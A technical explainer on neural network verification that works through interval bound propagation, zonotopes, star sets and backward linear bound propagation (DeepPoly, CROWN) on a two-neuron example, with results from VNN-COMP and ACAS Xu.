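# Set propagation, solver encoding and input splitting in neural network verifiers

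## What a neural network verifier has to prove

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a trained network's outputs for every input in some region. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time can't cover it. The verifier ends with a proof, an input that breaks the statement, or no answer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reported that the dedicated tools of its day could handle only very small networks, such as a single inner layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Researchers have compared their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which covers the latest edition, lists networks with about a hundred to 138 million adjustable parameters.

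### Networks and properties

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to each sum, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i computes

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

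where the matrix W_i holds the weights, the vector b_i holds the constants, and σ is the nonlinear "activation function". Most verification research concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which is max(0, z). It leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. The final layer usually has no ReLU.

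The ReLUs make verification hard. Without them, the layers would combine into one linear map, and a few lines of arithmetic would give its largest value over a box of inputs.

A property is a statement of the form "if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y". For an image classifier, X might contain every image in which each pixel value is within a small amount ε of its value in a given photograph. This set is an input box, meaning that each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit. Y contains the outputs in which the correct label scores higher than every other label. If the property holds, the network is "locally robust" at that photograph. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses small colour images with 3,072 pixel values each and sets ε to 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale of colour intensity.

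The field's other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Its developers wanted to replace a 2-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small networks that fit in under 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues listed ten properties that such networks should have. One is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Another is that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

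### Why testing does not settle the question

Engineers had already run the collision avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient proof, because the inputs vary continuously and a faulty region can lie between any two tested points. Even a grid of 100 values for each of five inputs takes ten billion runs and still leaves gaps. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, testing only the darkest and brightest setting of each would take 2^3072 runs, a number with 925 digits.

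Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, is a better way to search for violations than testing a grid of inputs. It starts from an input in the region and repeatedly moves it slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If it finds a violation, the input is a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network. Failure to find one is little evidence that none exists.

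The 2026 ACAS Xu results show that an attack can miss counterexamples that exist. The benchmark has 186 instances: the first four properties on all 45 networks, and the other six on one network each. Three tools settled every instance within the limit of 116 seconds, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. (In 2017, the first property alone took Katz and colleagues more than four days of computing, and four of the 45 networks timed out.) SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples only with projected gradient descent. It found them for 38 of the 47 instances and missed the other nine.

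Researchers can also cause such failures on purpose. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes networks trained to contain counterexamples that the usual attacks miss. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, note that every instance in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, so treating a failed attack as a proof would have been wrong every time.

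### From a property to a maximum

Most verifiers reduce the property to a single number. For the image classifier, this number is a wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. The property holds exactly when this difference stays below zero throughout the region for every wrong label, so the problem is to determine how large the difference can get.

The same method also works whenever the allowed outputs are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Cy ≤ d. Liu and colleagues point out that one can append a layer that computes Cy − d, followed by a step that takes the largest entry. The extended network has one output, and the original property holds exactly when that output never exceeds zero. The maximum can itself be computed with ReLUs, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical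 Systems*, describe a similar conversion of verification into computing the minimum or maximum of a network's output.

### A network with two neurons

A very small network makes it possible to compare methods on the same numbers. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1. Its two neurons receive the sums

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,

and its output is y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

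Each of the two neurons is either on or off, which gives four "activation patterns". The lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 are the diagonals of the input square, so each pattern corresponds to one of the four triangles they form. Within a triangle, each ReLU outputs either zero or its input, so y is linear and takes its largest value at a corner.

| z1 | z2 | Part of the square | y in that part | Largest y |
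|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right: x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2·x1 | 2, all along the edge x1 = 1 |
| on | off | top: x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | bottom: −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | left: −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, and the property holds with 0.5 to spare.

This works because there are only two neurons. With n of them there can be up to 2^n patterns, and for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network that comes to roughly 10^90. (The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.)

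Often, though, many neurons need no case distinction. A neuron is unstable if the computed bounds allow its weighted sum to be either negative or positive within the current region. Otherwise it is stable, and a verifier can replace it with zero or with the sum itself. Over the full square, z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. If the region shrinks to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, neither sum can drop below zero. Both neurons are then always on, so y equals 2·x1 and no split is needed. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, uses software that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function, which makes the same property harder to prove.

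### Sound and complete

A verifier can return three answers: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. A timeout counts as unknown. The competition's files describe the counterexample instead of the property. They are written in a common query language, VNN-LIB, which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formalizes. For the two-neuron network, the query would ask for x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 such that y is greater than 2.5. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists and the property is proved, while "sat" comes with a counterexample.

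A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a property holds. Developers are more reluctant to give up soundness than completeness, and the competition's scoring reflects this by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and none for an unknown, and deducting 150 for a wrong answer.

People build sound but incomplete verifiers mostly for speed. Finding the exact maximum of y can take a lot of computation, whereas finding an upper bound may take much less. In the two-neuron network, ReLU(z1) and ReLU(z2) can each reach 2, so y cannot exceed 4. That bound is correct but loose, since no single input brings both neurons to 2 at once. Because 4 is greater than 2.5, the bound leaves the property undecided, although the property is true. A bound of 2.4 would have proved it.

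No valid bound, however loose, can prove a false property such as y ≤ 1.5, because any valid upper bound on y must be at least 2, the true maximum. Loose bounds can therefore make a verifier incomplete, but not unsound. The advantage of accepting them is speed. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), a typical bounding method makes a fixed number of passes over the network's weights, while a complete verifier may, in the worst case, need time exponential in the number of unstable neurons.

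An incomplete verifier can leave many true properties unproved in practice. Apart from its attack, SuperSimple uses only these quickly computed bounds, and it never splits a problem. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 true properties and gave no wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues allow incomplete methods to return "violated" when a bound overshoots the threshold, even though this doesn't prove a violation. The competition's organisers require an actual input that violates the property. Soundness also depends on arithmetic. Computers run networks with rounded, finite-precision numbers, but verifiers often treat them as functions of exact real numbers, as Roy and colleagues observe. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents networks whose full-precision and deployed versions differ in ways that mislead every sound verifier known to its authors. "Sound" is thus a claim about the mathematical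 network, and it applies to the deployed one only if the verifier accounts for rounding.

### Three techniques

Liu and colleagues trace the methods in their survey to three basic ideas, which they call reachability, optimisation and search. These correspond to set propagation, solver encoding and splitting.

Set propagation starts from the input region and computes, at each layer in turn, a set that contains every value the network can take there. If the final set lies inside the allowed outputs, this proves the property. For ReLU networks, the reachable outputs always form a union of flat-sided shapes called polytopes, which can be computed exactly, but the number of polytopes can grow exponentially from layer to layer. Most methods therefore use a simpler, somewhat larger set at each layer. The bound of 4 above comes from using a box as that set.

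In solver encoding, the user writes each layer as a group of constraints, adds the negated property (here y > 2.5) and asks a general-purpose solver for values that satisfy them all. Weighted sums can be written directly as constraints, but ReLUs need either an exact encoding or a relaxation. An exact encoding gives each unstable neuron a yes-or-no variable for on and off, which preserves completeness but can be very slow. A relaxation replaces the ReLU with looser constraints that allow everything the network can do and possibly more. The solver then finishes sooner, but its bound may be too high.

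Splitting replaces one hard problem with several easier ones. Input splitting cuts the input region into smaller boxes, where fewer neurons tend to be unstable. Neuron splitting treats the on and off cases of an unstable neuron separately, and the table of four triangles shows the result of splitting every unstable neuron. The verifier still has to bound or solve each piece, because splitting alone doesn't prove the property.

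For that reason, the survey always pairs search with another method. Its five groups are reachability, two styles of optimisation, search with reachability, and search with optimisation. Tran and Xiang sort much of the same literature by the mathematics involved, into geometric methods, integer programming, logic solvers and other kinds of optimisation, which puts splitting under several headings. The survey's scheme suits current tools better, provided that reachability, optimisation and search are treated as techniques a tool can combine. The best-performing tools of 2026 all combined linear bound propagation, a form of set propagation, with systematic splitting, and the top two could also use an integer-programming solver.

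## Propagating boxes, zonotopes and star sets through the layers

To push a set of inputs through a network, a verifier needs a type of set that a computer can store and two operations on it, one for a layer's weighted sums and one for its ReLUs. The operations can be approximate, as long as each result contains every value the layer can produce from the previous set. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) took this scheme from abstract interpretation, a framework from the 1970s for proving facts about ordinary programs. Boxes, zonotopes and star sets are common choices. Every box is a zonotope and every zonotope is a star set, and the more general sets fit the possible values more closely but take more computation.

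### Boxes

A box stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and nothing else. Pushing boxes through a network goes by the name of interval bound propagation, or IBP. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each box as a centre μ, halfway between the limits, and a radius r, half the distance between them. A layer of weighted sums turns these into

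μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The centre passes through the layer like any ordinary input. The radius needs absolute values because, in the worst case, every input deviates in whichever direction raises the sum. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so it can act directly on the two limits: the interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

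In the two-neuron network, the input square has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). All four entries of |W| are 1, so z1 and z2 both get radius 2 and range over [−2, 2]. The ReLUs turn each interval into [0, 2], and adding the two gives y in [0, 4].

Each of these steps produced the smallest box that contains the image of the previous box, yet the final upper bound is twice the true maximum because a box cannot record that z1 and z2 depend on the same inputs. The pairs (z1, z2) that the network can produce form the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which fills only half of the square that IBP uses. The bound of 4 comes from the corner (2, 2), which lies outside the diamond. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, give a smaller example in which interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1].

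*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that the loss tends to grow with depth, since each layer starts from bounds that are already too wide. Mao and colleagues measure it by the "tightness" of IBP, which *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) defines as the radius of the best possible box divided by the radius that IBP computes. For a network without ReLUs, this means comparing the absolute value of the product of the weight matrices with the product of their absolute values. Removing the ReLUs from the two-neuron network gives y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so the best radius is 2. IBP gives 4 because it adds the contributions of +x2 and −x2, which cancel in the network, so the tightness is 1/2. Mao and colleagues show that tightness at initialisation falls with both depth and width.

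Gowal and colleagues avoid some of the loss of precision in the last layer. Suppose the correct label's score is a and a wrong label's score is a − 0.1, where a is a neuron with values in [0, 1]. If the verifier bounds the two scores separately, the bounds allow the wrong label to lead by up to 0.9. If it first subtracts the correct label's row of weights from the wrong label's, a cancels and the difference is exactly −0.1, which proves that the correct label always scores higher than this wrong one.

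### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of shared inputs. It describes every quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of common "noise symbols", each of which can take any value between −1 and 1:

x = c + G e, with every e_j in [−1, 1].

The columns of the matrix G are the zonotope's generators. A zonotope is a flat-sided shape symmetric about its centre, c. Coordinate i ranges over c_i plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row i of G. A linear layer replaces c with Wc + b and G with WG, and this step is exact.

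In the example, let x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. These expressions describe the diamond exactly. Without the ReLUs, z1 + z2 would be 2·e1, which gives the correct range [−2, 2].

An unstable ReLU bends the set into a shape that is usually not a zonotope. Gehr and colleagues handled this in AI2 by cutting the zonotope at zero, enclosing each part in a zonotope, setting the neuron to zero in the negative part, and enclosing both results in a single zonotope. This method also works for other kinds of set. Singh, Gehr and colleagues found it slow and imprecise in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, and replaced it in their system DeepZ with a formula that needs no cutting.

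DeepZ encloses the graph of the ReLU over [l, u] in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ. If the slope is small, the upper side has to sit high to cover the point (u, u), and the area is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l). If the slope is large, the lower side has to drop, and the area is λ·(−l)·(u − l). As λ rises, the first area shrinks and the second grows, so the smallest parallelogram is the one where they meet, at λ = u/(u − l). An unstable neuron's output then becomes

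λz + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul / (2(u − l)),

where e_new is a fresh noise symbol for the error. Stable neurons stay exact and add no symbol.

Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 1/2. The outputs are

ReLU(z1) → 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3

ReLU(z2) → 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4

and their sum is y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, which ranges over [−1, 3]. The e2 terms cancel, as they should, and the upper bound improves from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.5, so the property remains unproved. What keeps the bound loose is that e3 and e4 vary freely, whereas the true errors of the two neurons depend on x1 and x2.

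The lower bound is worse than the box's because the parallelogram's tilt extends it below zero, which allows a ReLU output of −1. For any slope λ between 0 and 1/2, the same calculation gives y between −2λ and 4 − 2λ. Slope 0 reproduces the box, and increasing the slope lowers both bounds. A verifier can compute both enclosures and intersect them, which here gives [0, 3].

A linear layer multiplies its weights by every generator, so p noise symbols take roughly as much computation as p ordinary runs of the layer. Each unstable neuron adds another symbol. Singh and colleagues accordingly measured longer running times for larger perturbations, which make more neurons unstable.

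Zonotopes take more computation than boxes but are much more precise. Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks that classify MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each property stated that the label stays the same under any brightening of the pixels that are already close to white. Ten images and six definitions of "close" gave 60 properties. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved 11 of them and zonotopes proved 43. AI2 could also track several zonotopes at once, merging two whenever their number exceeded a limit, but a limit of 64 raised the total only to 45. General polyhedra, which fit more tightly than zonotopes, took several days on the smallest networks.

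DeepZ was faster and more precise than AI2 on a 610-neuron MNIST network. On a network with 88,500 neurons, it proved 97 of 100 images robust at ε = 0.1, taking 133 seconds per image on average. That network was trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to prove robust, so the result may not hold for ordinary networks of the same size. DeepZ also accounts for rounding errors by storing each coefficient as an interval and rounding its ends outwards.

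### Star sets

A star set has the same form as a zonotope, but its coefficients obey any list of linear inequalities in place of the fixed limits −1 and 1:

x = c + Vα, with Cα ≤ d.

*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, introduced star sets to neural network verification. A linear layer changes c to Wc + b and V to WV, and leaves the inequalities on α unchanged. To keep only the points with h·x ≤ g, a verifier adds the inequality (hV)α ≤ g − h·c. The result is always another star set, whereas cutting a zonotope this way usually does not produce a zonotope.

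Earlier exact methods described polytopes by inequalities on the neurons' values themselves. These polytopes are also easy to cut, but propagating them through a linear layer takes a lot of computation. The drawback of a star set is that finding a neuron's range requires solving linear programs, whereas a zonotope requires only a sum of absolute values.

#### One relaxed star set

There are two ways to take a star set through a ReLU. The relaxed way keeps a single star set. For each unstable neuron it adds a new coefficient a, which stands for the neuron's output, and three inequalities:

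a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle, the "triangle relaxation" that solver-based methods also use. In the example, the last inequality becomes a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 for the first neuron and a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 for the second. Hence

y = a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

Since neither a1 nor a2 can be negative, y lies in [0, 3]. The upper bound equals the zonotope's because the triangle and the parallelogram share their top edge. Each unstable neuron adds three inequalities, so the linear programs get bigger from layer to layer.

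#### Exact star sets

The exact method splits the star set in two at each unstable neuron. The part with z ≥ 0 stays as it is, while in the part with z < 0 the neuron's value becomes zero. The split adds no approximation error, but it leaves two sets to propagate through the rest of the network.

In the example, z1 cuts the input square along one diagonal and z2 cuts both halves along the other, producing the four triangles from the previous section. The two ReLUs map these to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), two of that triangle's edges, and the point (0, 0). The largest y is 2 on the triangle and on each edge, and 0 at the point. The union of the four output ranges is exactly [0, 2], which proves y ≤ 2.5.

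The number of pieces can double at every unstable neuron, because the neuron splits every existing piece in which it can still have either sign. In the worst case there is one piece for every activation pattern. Usually there are far fewer, since earlier splits fix the sign of many later neurons. For one ACAS Xu network and input region, Tran and colleagues counted only 421 star sets.

With exact star sets, one can also find every counterexample. Each piece keeps its inequalities on the original inputs, so one can trace a violation back to the input region that causes it. For a property chosen to be false, 60 of the 421 pieces contained violations, and computing the full set of counterexamples from them took under a second.

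#### The original ACAS Xu experiment

Tran and colleagues compared their methods with several others on 17 ACAS Xu problems, all of which were true properties.

| Method | Proved, of 17 | Seconds per problem | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 5 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 1 |
| Relaxed star set | 16 | 5.5 to 14 | 1 |
| Exact star sets | 17 | 6 to 1,481 | 90 |
| Exact polytopes, earlier method | 10 | 233 to 2,759, with 7 timeouts at one hour | 90 |
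| Reluplex | 17 | 42 to 5,986 | 1 |

Exact star sets were on average 19 times as fast as Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, but much of that advantage came from running on 90 cores. On a problem that Tran and colleagues also timed on a single core, star sets took 790 seconds and Reluplex 653. The method suits parallel computing because the pieces can go through the layers independently. These times are now dated, since the best tools of 2026 settle every ACAS Xu instance in the competition in under two minutes.

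In the same paper, exact propagation proved one image robust up to ε = 0.0036 on an MNIST network with 140 neurons, compared with 0.0027 for the relaxed star set and 0.0025 for the zonotope. On a network with 250 neurons, it ran out of time after an hour. For larger networks, star sets need relaxation or special structure. Tran and Xiang describe ImageStars, a version for image classifiers that researchers applied to VGG16 and VGG19, networks with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters.

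### What intervals can and cannot certify

How loose an interval bound is depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. One extra neuron in the running example is enough to show this. Define

y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y),

which caps the output at 2. On the input square y never exceeds 2 anyway, so y′ and y are equal there. IBP first finds y in [0, 4] as before. Then 2 − y lies in [−2, 2], its ReLU lies in [0, 2], and y′ lies in [0, 2]. Plain boxes now give the exact range and prove that y′ ≤ 2.5, something that neither the zonotope nor the relaxed star set could do for the original network. (Knowing that the cap is harmless took a separate argument, so this is no shortcut for verifying y itself.)

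Baader and colleagues proved that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network gives tight IBP bounds. For every box in the region, IBP on that network returns an interval whose ends are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box. Their construction cuts the function's range into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network with the same kind of cap for each slice. Interval arithmetic therefore loses at most one slice's height of precision in each small network, and it loses precision in at most four of them.

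Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that seems to contradict this. Their data set has three points on a line, with a positive label at 0 and negative labels at −2 and 2. The boundaries between the labels lie halfway, at −1 and 1, so ideally the network's sign would be provably correct within any distance r < 1 of each point. No ReLU network of any size or shape lets IBP prove this for all three points and every r < 1.

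The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, has the correct signs. Over the interval [−r, r], IBP bounds each ReLU by [0, r] and hence f by [1 − 2r, 1]. IBP can therefore prove that f is positive on the interval only if r < 1/2, although f is positive there for every r < 1.

Other networks can do better than 1/2, but for every network, IBP fails on some interval strictly between −1 and 1. Any network with the correct signs is continuous and changes sign at −1 and 1, so it outputs 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network maps two different inputs to the same value, there is a box strictly inside the one they span for which IBP's output interval contains that value. So for some interval [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1, IBP's output interval contains 0, and IBP can't prove the sign there. For 1 − |x|, the interval from −1/2 to 1/2 is such an interval.

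The two theorems are compatible because each r below 1 has a network that works for it, even though no single network works for all of them. For r = 0.9, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.1 around the middle point and at most −0.1 around the others, so Baader and colleagues' theorem with δ = 0.05 supplies a network for which IBP proves all three signs. For r = 0.99, the margin shrinks to 0.01, and a new network with a smaller δ is necessary.

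The limits are stricter for networks with only one layer of ReLUs, and they apply even at a fixed radius. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (nine for α = 0.5), no one-layer network lets IBP prove the labels within a radius α of each point. One layer is enough to classify any number of such points correctly if no interval proof is required.

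Mirman and colleagues suggest that their theorems help to explain why provable accuracy is so far below ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best provable accuracy at the time was about 60%, while the best ordinary accuracy was over 95%. The theorems give only weak support for this explanation, because robustness tests on images fix a single ε and use deep networks, and the result of Baader and colleagues applies in that setting. They show that if some network is robust on the test images, another exists that IBP can certify on them. Their theorem doesn't establish how large that network must be or whether training can find it. Their construction places its pieces on a grid over the input space, which is infeasible for 3,072 pixel values.

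### Training networks for tight intervals

In practice, getting a network with tight intervals means including the intervals in its training. Gowal and colleagues compute bounds on the scores for each training image and form a worst case from the correct label's lower bound and every other label's upper bound. The training loss is a weighted average of the usual loss on the image and the loss on this worst case. Training starts with ε = 0 and all the weight on the usual loss, then raises ε gradually and shifts up to half of the weight to the worst case.

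IBP suits this purpose because it takes little compute and its bounds can be differentiated with respect to the weights. On a small MNIST network, a pass over the training images took 3.5 seconds with IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a method based on a tighter relaxation.

After such training, boxes are nearly as good as an exact solver. Gowal and colleagues counted the test images that each method failed to prove robust, including any that the network misclassified to begin with:

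| Test | Unproved by IBP | Unproved by an exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

The bounding method is the same one that proved only 11 of 60 properties in the AI2 experiment, but the networks are different. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training raises tightness once a network is wide enough. The linear case suggests how, because tightness there equals 1 exactly when all the paths from an input to an output contribute with the same sign, so that nothing cancels. Training against interval bounds penalises the cancellation that made the running example loose.

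Penalising weak interval bounds during training can help other verifiers as well. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* adds such a penalty when training networks that later become constraints in an optimisation problem, because weak bounds also weaken the solver's relaxation.

Surprisingly, training with zonotopes or other tight relaxations consistently does worse than training with boxes. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues that tighter relaxations make the training loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

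Provability has a price in ordinary accuracy. On a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection, Gowal and colleagues' network misclassified 84% of unaltered images, against 49% for a normally trained one. Recent methods therefore soften the interval loss by mixing in attacks. One of them, CC-IBP, replaces each score difference in the loss by

(1 − α) · (difference on an attacked image) + α · (IBP's bound on the difference),

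as De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes it. A small α favours ordinary accuracy. The resulting networks usually need more than boxes to verify, so researchers follow training with branch and bound.

De Palma, and Melis and colleagues, go further by training the network to imitate a "teacher" that learned only from attacks. De Palma's network copies the values in the teacher's last inner layer. Melis and colleagues instead match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each label, which in their own comparison raised the share of provably robust images by up to 5.4 percentage points. Both methods improve on earlier certified training, though De Palma still considers the ordinary accuracy of the best certifiable networks "far from ideal".

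## Propagating linear bounds backwards through the network

Linear bound propagation, in its most precise form, works backwards from the output, whereas boxes, zonotopes and star sets move forwards from the input. It starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values and substitutes one earlier layer after another until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs that is never below the network's output anywhere in the region, and a second pass gives one that is never above it. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the technique as the basis of state-of-the-art neural network verification. Many papers call it LiRPA, short for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis".

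### From the output back to the input

Substitution is easy for weighted sums, but a ReLU is not linear. The verifier therefore encloses each ReLU between two lines. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u, the lines are:

| Neuron | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Always on (l ≥ 0) | z | z |
| Always off (u ≤ 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable (l < 0 < u) | u(z − l)/(u − l) | αz, for any α from 0 to 1 |

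For an unstable neuron, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The verifier replaces the triangle's two lower edges with a single line through the origin, which stays below the ReLU graph for any slope between 0 and 1.

Let s_k = W_k h_{k−1} + b_k be the weighted sums in layer k and h_k = ReLU(s_k) its outputs, with h_0 = x. Suppose the verifier already has an upper bound on the network's output f in terms of layer k,

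f(x) ≤ A_k h_k + d_k,

where A_k is a row of coefficients and d_k is a number. At the last hidden layer, the weights and constant of the output layer supply both. To move back one layer, the verifier replaces every entry of h_k with one of its two lines. The sign of the entry's coefficient determines which one. If the coefficient is positive, a larger neuron value raises the sum, so the upper line is the safe choice. If it is negative, a smaller value raises the sum, and the verifier has to use the lower line. For a lower bound on f, the two cases swap.

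Let Â_k hold each coefficient multiplied by the slope of its line, and let d̂_k be d_k plus each coefficient multiplied by the intercept of its line. Substituting the formula for s_k then gives

A_{k−1} = Â_k W_k and d_{k−1} = d̂_k + Â_k b_k.

This second step is exact. Repeating both steps down to the input yields f(x) ≤ A_0 x + d_0. A linear function takes its largest value over a box at one of the corners, and the IBP formula for a single layer gives the value at this worst corner. For a box with centre c and radius r, the bound is

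f(x) ≤ A_0 c + |A_0| r + d_0,

and a lower bound subtracts |A_0| r in place of adding it. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, give similar formulas for other regions. If the region contains every input within a straight-line distance ε of c, for example, |A_0| r becomes ε times the length of the vector A_0.

In the two-neuron network, both sums range over [−2, 2], so the upper lines are z1/2 + 1 and z2/2 + 1. Both neurons have weight 1 in the output, and therefore

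y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The contributions of x2 cancel before the verifier looks for the worst corner, which gives a bound of 3. IBP takes the worst case at every layer and gets 4. The zonotope and the relaxed star set also give 3, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. At the corner (1, 1), the first neuron's line is exact. The second neuron's sum is 0 there, but its line allows an output of 1, which accounts for the whole error.

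For the lower bound, let both lower lines have slope α. Then

y ≥ αz1 + αz2 = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α.

Slope 1 gives a lower bound of −2, whereas slope 0 gives 0, the true minimum. Both bounds are valid, so α is a free parameter that affects precision but not soundness. Changing α can't tighten y ≤ 2.5, however, because that bound uses no lower lines.

### DeepPoly and CROWN

Two research groups developed nearly the same method from different starting points. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, started from program analysis. General polyhedra can describe a network's values with any number of linear inequalities, but that number can grow exponentially during the analysis. Their system, DeepPoly, therefore limits each neuron to one lower and one upper linear bound, plus an interval. The paper's illustration starts with the same two neurons as the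 running example and obtains the range [0, 3] for their sum.

Zhang and colleagues developed CROWN for robustness certification, where the aim is to find the largest ε at which an image's label provably cannot change. CROWN computes bounds for a trial value of ε, then raises or lowers ε by binary search. It generalises an earlier method, Fast-Lin, in which the lower line must be parallel to the upper one. These parallel lines form the same parallelogram as in DeepZ, and in the example they give the same lower bound as the zonotope, −1.

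Both groups choose the lower slope by minimising an area. The area between the lower line and the ReLU's graph is

(1 − α)·u²/2 + α·l²/2.

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at one end of the range, which is slope 1 if u > −l and slope 0 if u < −l. The two rules differ only when u = −l, where CROWN uses slope 1 and DeepPoly uses slope 0. This is the case in the running example, so CROWN returns [−2, 3] and DeepPoly returns [0, 3].

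By choosing slopes neuron by neuron, Zhang and colleagues certified an average ε of 0.00169 on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer. That is 26% larger than Fast-Lin's 0.00134, and computing it took somewhat less than twice as long.

DeepPoly accounts for rounding errors, which Fast-Lin ignores. During substitution, it evaluates the bound at every layer it passes, using the intervals it already has for the neurons there, and keeps the tightest result. Singh and colleagues also used it to verify rotations of an image by cutting the range of angles into smaller ranges and proving each separately.

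### Bounds on the hidden neurons

The lines for a ReLU depend on l and u, so the verifier needs an interval for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. In the first layer, each weighted sum is already a linear function of the input, so the worst-corner formula gives its exact range. For each later layer in turn, the verifier treats each neuron's weighted sum as if it were the network's output and substitutes back to the input. Loose intervals worsen later bounds because they make stable neurons look unstable and push the upper lines of unstable neurons further from the ReLU.

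This preparation accounts for most of the computation. In a network with m layers of n neurons, the coefficients for all the neurons in layer k form an n × n matrix, which the verifier multiplies by the weights of up to k layers. Each product takes about n³ multiplications, so the total over all layers is of order m²n³, while one ordinary run of the network takes about mn². For seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the bounds therefore require as much arithmetic as several thousand runs. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) describes back-substitution as the step of DeepPoly that takes the most computation, and notes that stopping at an earlier layer makes the analysis faster but less precise.

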